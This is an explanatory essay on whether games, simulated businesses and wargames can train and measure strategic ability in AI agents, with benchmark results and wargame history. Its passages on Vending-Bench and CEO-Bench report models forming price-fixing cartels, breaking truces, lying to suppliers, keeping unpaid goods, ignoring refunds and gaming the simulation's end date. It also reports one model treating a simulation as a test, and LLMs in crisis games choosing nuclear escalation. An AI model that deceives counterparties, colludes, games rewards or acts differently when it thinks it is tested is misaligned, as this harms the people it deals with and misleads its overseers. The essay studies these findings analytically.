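In one game, an agent had strong trade and alliances and was close to a diplomatic victory. For about a hundred turns, it failed to notice French culture spreading through every city on the map. By then it had no peaceful way to stop France, so it built two nuclear weapons and destroyed Toulouse, but France still won. In another game, an agent playing India built a strong scientific economy while France spread its religion for 76 turns. The agent had tools for tracking religion and instructions to use them.

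The paper attributes part of this to the interface. A human player sees a map, moving units and warnings all at once, but the agent sees only the information it requests. This makes the games an unfair comparison with people, and a few striking cases can't show how often such failures happen. The difficulty would still matter to the accounting firm, because its directors get no automatic warning when a rival starts making deals with accountants, and someone has to think of checking.

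### Can models learn a board game by playing it repeatedly?

Earthborne Rangers is a little-known board game about exploring a wilderness. Epoch AI chose it because models were unlikely to have seen much about it in training. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) describes tests in which models played the opening part of the game 10 or 30 times. This part takes an experienced person two to four hours. The models could take notes between games and were told that only the last fifth of their games would count.

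At that time, their scores stayed roughly flat. The models made two main mistakes:

- They took too much damage. Damage removes cards from a player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. An expert loses about 0.6 cards per round, and random play loses 3.5. The best models lost 2.1, which gave them about half as many rounds as the expert.
- They experimented too little. Players choose a deck before each game, and the best deck may allow twice the score of the worst. There were 32 broad types to choose from, but each model used its favourite type in at least half of its practice games.

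Detailed advice from an experienced player helped the models complete only 2 to 3.5 more of the 21 objectives, although a more specific guide later had a larger effect.

These results went out of date within months. Epoch AI's current results, in *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, show that since the release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, frontier models have scored above the median human on average and have occasionally matched the best human. The human players were paid volunteers, 13 of whom completed the experiment. Astra's score had jumped partly because it learned to exploit one card that avoids many of the game's difficulties. The best human player had used the same card. Epoch AI then removed the card, and Astra's published score comes from games without it.

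Models have also begun to learn from practice. Epoch AI compares a model's score after ten games with its score when it gets only two and must do well immediately. In July, the extra practice made no clear difference or lowered scores. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with the extra practice in one version of the test, and other leading models completed two or three more.

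The model learns this way without further training, because it changes its notes rather than its parameters. If agents can do the same at work, developers won't have to teach them every strategy in advance. But the players in this test could keep restarting the same game, which the accounting firm can't do in its market.

### Playing games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark released in March 2026, contains 135 small game-like puzzles without instructions, so the player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all of them. According to *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, a blog post from the spring, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%.

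In July, The Decoder reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 with the official set-up, which discarded the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that this made the model look much weaker than it was. OpenAI tripled the scores by keeping earlier reasoning and summarising old parts of the conversation instead of cutting them off. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, replied that a fair comparison required the same set-up for all models.

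It now publishes results for both. In the standard set-up, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted set-up also keeps its hidden reasoning and summarises long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores for different amounts of reasoning:

| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
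| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Very high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Better memory helped far more than extra reasoning. With the adapted set-up, Astra scored 97% even at the lowest reasoning setting. A model can therefore score low on a long task because it keeps losing its earlier thoughts, rather than because it can't plan.

In the adapted set-up at maximum effort, Astra also needed fewer actions than the typical successful person on 96% of levels. The human results came from about 500 members of the public, whom ARC Prize had not selected for skill at puzzles. Astra wrote short notes on how objects behaved and planned its moves from those rules rather than trying actions at random.

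Developers may have trained their models on similar games, so these scores don't show that general training alone produced the improvement. Epoch AI had suggested in July that focused training could probably raise scores on games like Earthborne Rangers. ARC Prize also notes that its puzzles have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike the real world. A model can learn what a button does by pressing it, because the button will do the same thing next time, but a rival company may match the accounting firm's first price cut and ignore the second.

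## Can simulated companies and societies teach strategy?

A simulated company is closer to the accounting firm's situation than a puzzle with fixed rules is. Customers leave without saying why, rivals catch up, and money spent in March may bring in revenue in June or never. But a computer can run the simulation far faster than real time and read the final bank balance, which gives developers a verifiable reward for something that resembles management.

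### How a simulated company produces a score

*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) has AI agents run a fictional software company for 500 days. The company starts with $1 million and no customers. The agent can use 34 tools to set prices, buy advertising, fund research, negotiate with large customers and post on simulated social media. If the company's cash falls below zero, it goes bankrupt and the run ends. Otherwise, the agent's score is the company's cash on the last day.

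Each simulated customer has a maximum price and a minimum acceptable quality, and the agent can't see either. It also can't see how satisfied customers are. It has to work this out from sales records, cancellations and complaints, as a real manager would. Each day, the simulator updates the company's cash:

cash tomorrow = cash today + subscriptions + income from ads in the product − computing − support − development − research − advertising

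It also calculates how many potential customers to expect, roughly as follows:

potential customers = reputation × room left in the market × economic and seasonal effects × (advertising + word of mouth)

Suppose the agent halves its spending on customer support. Its cash balance improves the same day. Over the next few weeks, complaints pile up, some customers cancel, and the company's reputation falls. If reputation falls by 20%, the same advertising brings in 20% fewer potential customers, but the agent has no record showing that the support cut was the cause.

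The simulated competitor responds to the agent only through a formula that raises the quality customers expect. Expectations rise on a fixed schedule, and they also rise by 20% to 50% of any improvement the agent makes. Improvements aimed at one group of customers are harder to copy. When Chen and colleagues removed the competitor, the task became much easier for the one model they tested this way.

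Sixteen models had three runs each. Only three finished above $1 million in their best run: Claude Fable 5 with $12.6 million, GPT-5.6 Sol with $11.3 million and Claude Opus 4.8 with $2.4 million. All three also went bankrupt at least once, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so twice, both times around day 190.

A simple program without a language model beat all the models, with $15.8 million. It kept its prices fixed, concentrated on a few groups of customers, and adjusted its computing capacity to recent use. But the comparison is unfair to the models, because Chen and colleagues had picked the program's settings by trying many combinations in the simulator, while the models had no practice runs. The program's success also suggests that practice in a simulator can produce a good strategy for that simulator, since trying many settings and keeping the best is a crude form of training.

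### Vending machines, start-ups and online shops

Other simulated businesses emphasise different parts of strategy. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It finds suppliers by email, haggles over prices and deals with refund requests. Some suppliers cheat or fail to deliver. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, finished with an average of $15,515.

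*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can learn which clients to avoid. The model runs a simulated start-up for a year, starting with $200,000 and earning money by completing contracts. About a third of the clients are dishonest. After the model accepts a contract, they add so much work that it can almost never meet the deadline. These clients also offer good pay, so the model can recognise them only from its own record of failures. The software deletes all but the last 20 turns of the conversation, so the model has to keep notes to remember anything older.

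Five of the 12 models made a profit on average. Using notes was the best predictor of success. Dishonest clients caused 47% of the bankruptcies, yet in two thirds of the runs the model's notes never mentioned a list of clients to avoid. The best models worked repeatedly with one or two good clients, who then required less work for each contract.

*Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026) simulates a shop that starts with $80,000, buys products from suppliers and sells them in several countries. The products, prices and delivery times come from Alibaba listings, and the tariff changes are based on real ones between the United States and China. Across 15 models, 51% of the runs lost money. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest average result, at $188,488.

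| Simulation | Starting money | Best AI result | Best comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEO-Bench | $1 million | $12.6 million, best single run | $15.8 million, fixed program |
| Vending-Bench 2 | $500 | $15,515, average | About $63,000, estimate for a strong human strategy |
| Business Arena | $80,000 | $188,488, average | $436,195, program designed by experts |

The vending machine estimate comes from Andon Labs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. All the comparisons in the table come from people who built the simulators and knew how they worked. The comparisons show that much better strategies exist, but not that an ordinary manager would find one on the first attempt.

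### Noticing a problem without acting on it

In *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026) designed SMB Bench to find out which part of strategy a model lacks, because final balances don't show this. For 90 days, a model buys fruit and vegetables for a wholesaler that sells to shoppers and to six restaurants and caterers. The model's score is the change in the value of the business.

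Two of the simulator's rules make the buyer's mistakes hard to see. When a shelf is empty, the records show no sales, so low sales can mean low demand or no stock. And in some versions, restaurants that receive less than they ordered gradually order less. If deliveries fall 10% short for three weeks, a restaurant cuts its orders by two thirds. The buyer can prevent this by switching on a protection setting, which buys missing goods from a local market at about 2.5 times the wholesale price.

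Bansal and colleagues used six simulated businesses, each with three versions that look identical on the first day. In the first version, customers don't react to short deliveries. In the second, they do. In the third, they also react, and the cheapest supplier becomes unreliable after three weeks. Comparing the versions let the researchers check whether a model changed its behaviour in response to losing customers or would have changed it anyway.

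| Buyer | Average profit per quarter |
|---|---|
| Program that knows the future | $16,923 |
| Program that follows experienced wholesalers' practices | $10,795 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $7,749 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $7,703 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $7,275 |
| Fixed buying rule | $6,412 |
| GPT-6 Luna, the lowest of 16 models | −$8,667 |

Only three of the 16 models beat the fixed buying rule. The rule estimates demand from the last 14 days and orders enough from the cheapest supplier to last until a day and a half after the next delivery.

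Models often wrote down the right diagnosis and then did little about it. Bansal and colleagues found 136 cases in which a model had recorded its demand forecast. In 79% of them, the model stocked less than 60% of the amount it had predicted. GPT-6 Astra once noted that broccoli had been out of stock for seven days but kept ordering too little, and broccoli was out of stock on nine of the next ten days. When the researchers replayed cases like this with orders that matched the models' notes, profits rose.

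The pattern was similar for lost customers. Customers reacted to short deliveries in 323 quarters. Models connected the falling orders with their own failures in 21.4% of those quarters, and in only 3.7% did they also protect all six customers within three days of writing this down. Claude Opus 5.5 once blamed outside demand on day 33 and didn't switch on protection until day 71. Many players of the beer distribution game also blamed customers for swings that the players themselves had caused.

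These two percentages somewhat understate the models' skill, because a model that protected its customers from the start would have few short deliveries to explain and so would rarely count as making the connection. By day 14, Gemini 4 Argon was protecting all its customers and GPT-6 Astra nearly all. After day 14, however, none of the nine models studied in detail clearly increased protection more when customers reacted than when they didn't. Claude Fable 5.1 increased it more when they didn't, so its change was probably not a response to losing customers.

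One run of Gemini 4 Argon shows what good learning would look like. On day 2, the model protected two customers and left four unprotected. On day 10, it noticed that those four had cut their orders by about half while the other two had not, and it protected the four that morning. This was in effect a small experiment, and the accounting firm could run one too by improving its support in only one region.

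### Training from the middle of a quarter

Bansal and colleagues then tried to train a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, after two attempts with simpler methods had failed. In one, they rewarded good decisions about restocking onions. The scores for these decisions rose, but profit over the full 90 days fell, because products share delivery trucks, storage and cash. In the other, they trained an older Qwen model to imitate 44 of the most profitable runs by stronger models. That model broke down in 17 of 24 test runs, often because of errors in its commands, and never beat the run it was continuing. This may be because the records contained the stronger models' actions but not their private reasoning.

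The method they settled on resembles the return to an earlier position that helps programs learn chess:

1. Pick a morning between day 60 and day 85 from a stronger model's recorded run.
2. Replay the run up to that morning, so that the stock, cash, customers and future chance events are all the same.
3. Let the model continue from there four times, to the end of the quarter.
4. Give each continuation a score of 1 if it finishes with more profit than the recorded run, and 0 if it doesn't or if it breaks down.
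5. Make the decisions in the better continuations more likely.

The size of the change depends on

A = (R − R̄) / R̄,

where R is a continuation's score and R̄ is the average of the four. If one of the four succeeds, R̄ = 0.25, so the success counts as +3 and each failure as −1. Eight of the 16 groups of continuations had mixed results, and the model could learn only from those.

This method makes credit assignment easier, since the score depends on 5 to 30 days of decisions instead of 90. It also removes some of the luck from the score, because all four continuations face the same events.

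Scoring continuations by profit in dollars gives more information than one bit each, but it had a bad side effect. A run that broke down counted as a loss of $65,000, so if one of the four continuations broke down, the other three looked excellent even when their profits were poor. For example, if three continuations each lose $20,000 and the fourth breaks down, the dollar-based method that Bansal and colleagues tested would give each of the three an advantage of $45,000 / 3 = $15,000. Training on dollar scores from the same starting points lowered the share of completed runs from 100% to 69%, while the one-bit method ended at 94%.

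### Results on an unseen business

Bansal and colleagues trained the model on four of the six businesses, kept a fifth for development, and tested the model once on the sixth, for 12 quarters. They gave the trained and untrained versions the same instructions.

| Result on the unseen business | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Average profit per quarter | −$5,984 | −$4,495 |
| Protection reversals per quarter | 5.8 | 1.0 |
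| Quarters with a loss above $10,000 | 3 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| Recognised that empty shelves hide demand | 84.7% | 85.6% |

A protection reversal occurs when the model switches off protection it had already given customers. In its worst quarter, the untrained model saw a single normal onion order after a short delivery, concluded that customers did not mind shortages, and issued 31 commands to switch protection off within two days. Training made reversals much rarer but barely changed how often the model recognised that sales understate demand when shelves are empty, so it improved the model's consistency rather than its understanding.

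The $1,489 gain in profit may be due to chance. Its standard error was $1,133, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about −$730 to $3,710. The trained model still lost money on a business where GPT-6 Astra made $1,969 a quarter.

People, not the model, discovered the strategy of protecting customers. They found it in the records of the training businesses and put it in the instructions. Better instructions raised the untrained model's result on the development business from −$8,599 to $1,216, partly by preventing breakdowns. Training added another $1,203, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers counted only completed quarters. They would have chosen the untrained version under their own selection rule, but they tested both.

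The trained model consistently tried to keep its promise to customers, but doing so is profitable only if the company also plans its stock and cash around that promise. The model kept too little stock and relied on the expensive local market to make up the shortfall. It spent $11,868 a quarter there, compared with GPT-6 Astra's $4,190, and in 5 of the 12 quarters it didn't have enough cash to buy all the missing goods.

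The training used only 64 continuations in four rounds, so its modest results are little evidence of what a large developer could achieve. All the continuations also began on day 60 or later, so the model never practised the opening weeks, when a buyer establishes its habits. Bansal and colleagues suggest starting from earlier days next. This would lengthen the time between a decision and its score, and make each score less informative about any one decision.

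### Can thousands of generated businesses help?

An agent trained on four wholesalers may learn facts about those wholesalers rather than about business in general. More variety could help, as it did for models trained on many kinds of games, but building a simulator by hand takes a long time. Jeong and Yoon (2026) automated this work in *AGENTMERCURY*. Their system turns a short description of a business into working software with databases, tools and company rules, then creates tasks for an agent. It produced 4,783 environments covering 14 industries and 50 countries.

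A task might require an agent to record an order in one system and create the matching invoice in another. The software doesn't create the invoice automatically, and the agent may have to search company documents for the rule that requires it. At the end, a program checks the databases for the right records, so most of the scoring doesn't depend on a judge's opinion.

Training on these tasks raised a small model's average score on a separate test of office work from 12.3 to 15.7. Its score on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, rose from 45.9 to 56.0, although the training tasks were about business. A larger model improved from 24.8 to 28.1 on the office test and from 31.1 to about 42 on a test of using software tools. Jeong and Yoon compared the trained models with untrained ones, so these results don't show whether the same amount of training on other tasks would have helped as much.

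This is good evidence that business simulations can teach skills useful outside them, but the skills aren't mainly strategic. None of the tests in which the models improved required running a company for months or dealing with a rival. The practice tasks also had definite correct results that could be checked in a database, such as whether the accounting firm had invoiced a customer. Strategic decisions, such as whether to pursue that customer in the first place, can't be checked that way.

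Jeong and Yoon also trained a model to build environments. Given 30 new business descriptions, it produced a working environment for one of them before training and for 25 afterwards. Developers may soon have as many practice businesses as they want. But the 12 automatic checks test whether the software is complete and consistent, so a simulated company can pass them all even if its customers behave unlike any real ones.

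### Societies of language-model agents

Developers can also let language models play the customers, suppliers and rivals. The best-known early example is *Generative Agents* (2023), in which Joon Sung Park and colleagues put 25 simulated people in a small virtual town. Each agent recorded its experiences, retrieved relevant memories, drew general conclusions from them, and planned its day. After the researchers gave one agent the idea of holding a Valentine's Day party, the agents spread invitations and several turned up at the right time. The notes in YC-Bench draw on this memory design.

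Such a society can produce strategic situations that nobody wrote into the rules. In a competitive version of Vending-Bench, several models run vending machines in the same place and can email one another. The website Claude World reports that Claude Opus 4.6 organised its three competitors into a price-fixing cartel. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 also proposed or joined such schemes, then broke 11 truces. It had recognised at one point that fixing prices could violate American competition law.

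These agents faced rivals that could negotiate, cheat and retaliate, whereas CEO-Bench represents competition with a formula. Such practice could teach an agent when an alliance is likely to break down. But it has the same weakness as self-play in Diplomacy, because the agent learns how other language models behave. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), three newer models did not collude, so an agent that had learned to expect cartels from older models would have misjudged them.

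### How agents exploit simulators

A language model that plays a supplier can be far too trusting. In Vending-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 got a 40% price cut from one supplier by claiming to be a loyal customer that ordered more than 500 units a month and bought from nobody else. It had in fact bought from competitors, and it placed only one more order with that supplier. Chen and colleagues cite the risk that suppliers played by a language model may reward unrealistic promises as a reason for using fixed rules in CEO-Bench.

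The models in the September tests deceived suppliers too. Claude Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misrepresented agreed terms, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. Training a model on its final balance in this simulator would reinforce whichever of these habits raised the balance. A real supplier might check the order history, demand payment or warn other companies.

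Models can likewise learn the wrong lesson when a simulation lacks penalties. Claude Opus 5 paid only $8.54 in refunds over six competitive runs. In one of them, it reasoned that there was no clear penalty for ignoring customers' emails. But winning didn't always require dishonesty. TechRepublic reports that GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 in refunds and still won.

An agent can also exploit the fact that a simulation ends. CEO-Bench counts only the cash left on day 500, so any revenue customers would bring in later adds nothing to the score. In their best runs, GPT-5.6 Sol had no customers left by day 420, and Claude Opus 4.8 lost all of its customers even earlier, after switching from growth to collecting money. Both finished with well above the starting sum, but the owners of a real software company would probably not consider that a success. SMB Bench discourages such behaviour by subtracting from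 the final score an estimate of future sales lost through short deliveries.

Pan and colleagues tested Business Arena for shortcuts before relying on its scores. They compared programs that used each part of the simulator as intended with programs that ignored or misused it. For example, setting prices that covered all costs earned $50,300 more than charging extreme prices and $108,400 more than selling close to cost. The intended behaviour did better in all five comparisons. But they could test only the shortcuts they had thought of, and a model trained for millions of steps might find others, as the weak Go player did against KataGo.

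A shortcut could do more damage in a simulated society, where many agents learn at once. Suppose that copies of one model run all the companies in a simulated market, and one copy discovers that suppliers believe anything it tells them. If lying raises its profits, training that rewards profit will make every copy more likely to lie. Soon most of the training data will come from a market where lying works, so developers would have to find and remove the flaw early.

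### Do simulated people respond as real people do?

The simulation gap is the difference between what works in a simulator and what works in the world it imitates. Suppose that cutting prices by 30% would earn the accounting firm $400,000 if its rivals ignored the cut, and lose it $200,000 if they matched it. In the simulator, rivals match price cuts 20% of the time, so the average result is

0.8 × $400,000 − 0.2 × $200,000 = $280,000.

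If real rivals would match the cut 80% of the time, the firm should instead expect to lose $80,000. Running the simulation more often won't reveal this. The expected squared error in the estimate is

σ² / n + b²,

where σ² is the variance of the results, n is the number of simulated runs, and b is the difference between the simulated and real averages, here $360,000. A million runs make the first term tiny and leave the second unchanged. The agent would become more and more skilled at a market that doesn't exist.

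Developers have narrowed the gap between simulation and reality for things they can measure. Business Arena uses real product prices, and Bansal and colleagues fitted their simulated shoppers' demand to data from real shops. How people respond to a company's decisions is much harder to measure. The rule that restaurants cut their orders by two thirds after three weeks of short deliveries is an assumption, and an agent trained on it will learn to protect customers as much as that assumption makes worthwhile.

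Language models might supply more realistic responses, since they have learned from so much human writing. But *Generative Agents* tested only whether people found the behaviour believable, and believable behaviour can be inaccurate. Joon Sung Park and colleagues measured accuracy in a later study, *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024). They interviewed about 1,000 Americans for two hours each and built an agent from each interview. The agents predicted people's answers to a large social survey 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

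But answering a survey is very different from responding to a competitor. Survey respondents have little reason to mislead, and their answers don't depend on what an opponent will do next. The accounting firm also can't interview its rivals' directors for two hours. In MIT's negotiation competition, where people and AI agents did respond to a counterpart, people's impressions correlated only moderately with the agents'.

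Developers could make an agent less dependent on one set of assumptions by varying them across simulated markets. If rivals matched price cuts 20% of the time in some markets and 80% in others, the agent would have to find out which kind it was in, perhaps by cutting the price of one product first. It would then learn how to investigate a market, which is probably more useful than a fixed opinion about how rivals behave. This works only if the real market resembles at least some of the simulated ones.

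The gap can also arise because the agent knows that the business isn't real. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, Claude Fable 5.2 recognised Vending-Bench 2 and recalled details from a paper about the test. It suspected a trap when a supplier went bankrupt, and it took customers' complaints for test questions. It was partly right, since the designers had planned such problems. The model placed small orders, missed wholesale discounts and came 12th, although its suspicion may not have caused the poor result.

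Comparing the same models in simulated and real businesses would give the best estimate of the gap, but there is very little evidence so far. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and two other leading models lost money in all 15 businesses they started, but 77 hours is too short to judge a strategy that might need a year.

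## Can wargames teach strategy?

A wargame is a simulated conflict in which people make decisions for each side, and those decisions change what happens next. Armed forces have used wargames for two centuries to train officers and examine plans, and some companies use them to explore how competitors might respond. Opponents in a wargame can think and adapt, unlike the competitor in CEO-Bench, which is a formula. But somebody has to decide what each move achieves, and that person may be wrong.

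### How a wargame runs

Suppose the accounting firm's directors spend a day playing a wargame before they cut prices. A designer writes the scenario, which describes the market, each company's finances and what each side knows. The directors play their own firm, some of the sales staff play one rival, and a retired industry executive plays the other. Each turn represents three months, and the teams write down their moves in secret. The firm cuts its price by 30%, and one rival offers the country's accountants exclusive contracts.

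Umpires then decide the effects of these moves, a step wargamers call adjudication. They might rule that the firm gains 400 customers but loses a third of the accountants who recommend it. Each team learns only what its company could have found out, then plans its next move. After six turns, everyone meets for a debrief, where the teams explain what they intended, what they believed about one another and when they changed their minds.

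The directors see the apparent result of a price cut within an hour instead of after two years. However, the 400 customers come from the umpires' opinion or from a formula the designer wrote. If the umpires think small businesses care mostly about price, the cut will succeed in the game. Winning therefore doesn't establish how the real market would respond. The rival teams' moves are better evidence because the umpires did not choose them, though the salespeople on those teams may not act as the real rival's directors would.

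### Rules and umpires

*Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) describes three methods of adjudication from the US Naval War College's handbook for wargamers. In rigid adjudication, umpires apply fixed rules and data. In free adjudication, they rely on their professional judgment. Semi-rigid adjudication starts with the rules, but the lead umpire can change the result.

Fixed rules limit how far an umpire can favour one side, but they cover only the moves that the designer foresaw. If a rival in the accounting game asked the tax office to delay electronic invoicing, rules about prices and advertising would not determine the result. According to a 2026 article in War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, rigid games can also simplify war until it no longer resembles reality, and the effort of following the rules can distract players from the lesson.

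Free umpires, who use their own judgment instead of fixed rules, can rule on any move, but the players then compete partly to convince them. Epstein cites the wargaming researcher Stephen Downes-Martin, who regards the umpire as the dominant player because the umpire decides how moves turn out and so controls the world the other players see.

The rules determine who wins in both Stratego and a wargame. Stratego's rules can't be inaccurate because they define the game, but a wargame's rules are a theory of how a war or a market works. Players who practise long enough will learn that theory's errors as well as what it gets right.

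### Four famous wargames

In 1824, the Prussian lieutenant Georg von Reisswitz published rules for Kriegsspiel, a game his father had invented. Two teams gave orders for troops on a detailed map, and an umpire worked out the losses with dice and tables. Players saw only the enemy units their troops could have seen. By the 1870s, according to Epstein, many umpires had replaced the tables with their own judgment because the rules were too slow.

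Nobody can tell how much Prussia's wargame contributed to its victories over Austria in 1866 and France in 1870–71. Records show that Prussian officers played the game widely, and after the wars many people credited it with the victories and other armies copied it. But Prussia also had large trained reserves, railways that moved them quickly, and better artillery than the French. Germany later lost the First World War, although its officers had still been playing wargames before it.

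The US Naval War College has a stronger case that its wargames taught strategy. Between the world wars, its students played more than 300 games, many of them against "Orange", the code name for Japan. Admiral Chester Nimitz exaggerated when he said after the war that nothing in the Pacific had surprised the navy except Japan's suicide attacks. The navy did not know the range of Japan's best torpedo, so the games' designers couldn't write accurate rules for it. The navy lost ships to that torpedo in night battles in 1942 and 1943.

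The games were more useful for planning the route to Japan. In early games, the American fleet sailed straight across the Pacific and arrived weak and far from any repair yard. Repeated failures helped persuade planners to advance from island to island, building bases on the way. This lesson depended mostly on distances and the ships' fuel consumption, which the designers knew and represented accurately in the rules.

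The best-known story of a corrupted wargame comes from a 1951 book by two Japanese naval officers, Mitsuo Fuchida and Masatake Okumiya. In May 1942, the Japanese navy rehearsed its attack on Midway Island. Okumiya, an umpire, rolled dice for an American air raid from the island. He rolled nine hits, which sank two Japanese carriers. Admiral Matome Ugaki, who was running the game, reduced this to three hits and one sunken carrier, and even that carrier returned for the next stage. A month later, Japan lost four carriers in the real battle.

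Ugaki's ruling was closer to what happened in the battle than the dice result was. The bombers based on Midway scored no hits on the real carriers, and dive bombers from American carriers sank them. The popular version, in which the game predicted the defeat and Ugaki suppressed the warning, is therefore misleading. Historians distrust Fuchida on other points, although his co-author Okumiya witnessed the ruling himself. Their book also contains a more useful warning that gets less attention. Ugaki asked what the carriers would do if an American fleet appeared while their planes were away bombing the island, and the answer suggested that nobody had a plan.

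In Millennium Challenge 2002, a US military exercise that cost about $250 million, retired general Paul Van Riper commanded the forces of an unnamed country in the Persian Gulf. He sent orders by motorcycle messenger to avoid electronic eavesdropping, then attacked by surprise with missiles and small boats. In the computer simulation, the attack sank 16 American ships.

The organisers refloated the ships because about 13,500 people were taking part and many had live exercises to complete. But they later restricted Van Riper's air defences too, and he stopped commanding his side in protest. The military admitted in its own report that the controllers had restricted his forces until the ending was scripted. The interference is therefore well documented, but the common claim that the exercise proved small boats can defeat the US Navy is much less certain. That result came from one attack in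 one simulator, and depended on what its designers assumed about missiles and ships' defences.

### Does role-play improve forecasts?

The forecasting researchers Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong tested whether role-play could predict decisions in real conflicts. They described nine disputes without identifying them. These included a nurses' pay dispute, a company takeover and an argument between countries over water. Participants then chose from a short list of possible decisions.

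Green and Armstrong reported in 2011 that students who tried to predict the decisions made in real conflicts by thinking carefully about each side's point of view were right 33% of the time. Naval postgraduate students with relevant expertise were right 31% of the time, and random guessing would have been right 28% of the time. When other students took the roles and negotiated with one another, their decisions matched the real ones 60% of the time.

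This is the best evidence that a game can reveal something its players would not have worked out alone. A person can imagine a rival's first response much more easily than the fifth, after four rounds of argument. However, nine conflicts is a small sample, and the researchers chose the conflicts and wrote the roles themselves. Role-play also predicted only what people would decide. The accounting firm might use it to predict whether rivals will match a price cut, but not how many customers the cut will attract.

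Evidence on business wargames is weaker. In the 1950s, the American Management Association adapted wargames for executives, and business schools soon used management games widely. John Washbush and Jerry Gosen tested students before and after such games and reported in 2001 that the students' scores improved. But the students whose simulated companies performed best had not learned more than the others. Students in Paich and Sterman's market experiment likewise earned more with practice but did not learn why sales collapsed. Most accounts of corporate wargames come from the consultants who run them, and firms have little reason to publish accounts of games that produced bad advice.

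### Do games need to predict anything?

Many practitioners would reply that these tests measure the wrong thing. Peter Perla, whose book *The Art of Wargaming* (1990) is a standard work, argues that wargames help players discover questions they had not thought to ask, rather than make predictions. The economist Thomas Schelling made the related point that nobody can list the things that would never occur to them. In a wargame, an opponent can bring up some of those things.

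Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, in an essay for the website War on the Rocks, likewise call the output of wargames "human data". They think much of the value lies in how players reach their decisions, particularly when a game is played only once or twice. Rautenbach, in *Play to prevent*, adds that wargame players behave more like real decision-makers than survey respondents do, because their choices have consequences.

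Ugaki's question about Midway fits Perla's argument well. The question was worth asking even if the dice were wrong, and the Japanese navy would have benefited from answering it. But the argument is hard to test, because nobody counts the good questions that players would have asked without the game. If Perla is right, wargames are also less suitable for reinforcement learning, because a score for winning leaves out most of a game's value, which lies in the debrief.

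### When language models play the leaders

Concern that computers might make wargames more violent is older than language models. Emery found in 2021 that computer assistance could make play more rational but also increase nuclear use, according to *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024).

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, reported the first well-known experiment in which language models made all the decisions. According to a Stanford HAI policy brief, eight "nation agents" ran on one of five models, such as GPT-4 or Claude 2, and each received a description of its country. Over 14 turns, the agents chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in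 rare cases they used nuclear weapons. These models are now obsolete. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) later showed that two simple, non-technical changes to the set-up reduced escalation substantially, so the results depended on the set-up as well as the models.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran a longer and more detailed simulation at King's College London. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in a crisis. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In every turn, each model went through three stages:

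1. It assessed the situation, the opponent and its own judgment.
2. It predicted the opponent's next action and gave its confidence.
3. It announced what it intended to do and privately chose what it would do.

Both sides acted at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war. The models saw descriptions of the actions without numbers. To represent accidents, the simulator occasionally replaced a side's chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only that side knew.

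| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached full nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 7% |

The wins exclude games in which a model played itself. The last two columns include those games and cover only 14 results per model, so 7% is a single case. Gemini's single case was the only time a model deliberately chose full nuclear war. Both of GPT-5.2's cases came from simulated accidents, although it had already chosen extreme actions. No model made a concession. *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026) reports that when one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

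The models did some things that strategy requires. While the stakes were low, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time, which made it seem reliable. Once the conflict turned nuclear, it usually did more than it had announced. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was so restrained that opponents learned to ignore its threats. In one game with a deadline, Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would hold back again, just before GPT-5.2 launched a large nuclear attack.

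GPT-5.2's behaviour changed so much with the deadline that what Payne calls its "strategic personality" is a poor guide to what it will do in a new situation. The deadline may not fully explain the change, because the scenarios also differed in other ways.

### Where does the escalation come from?

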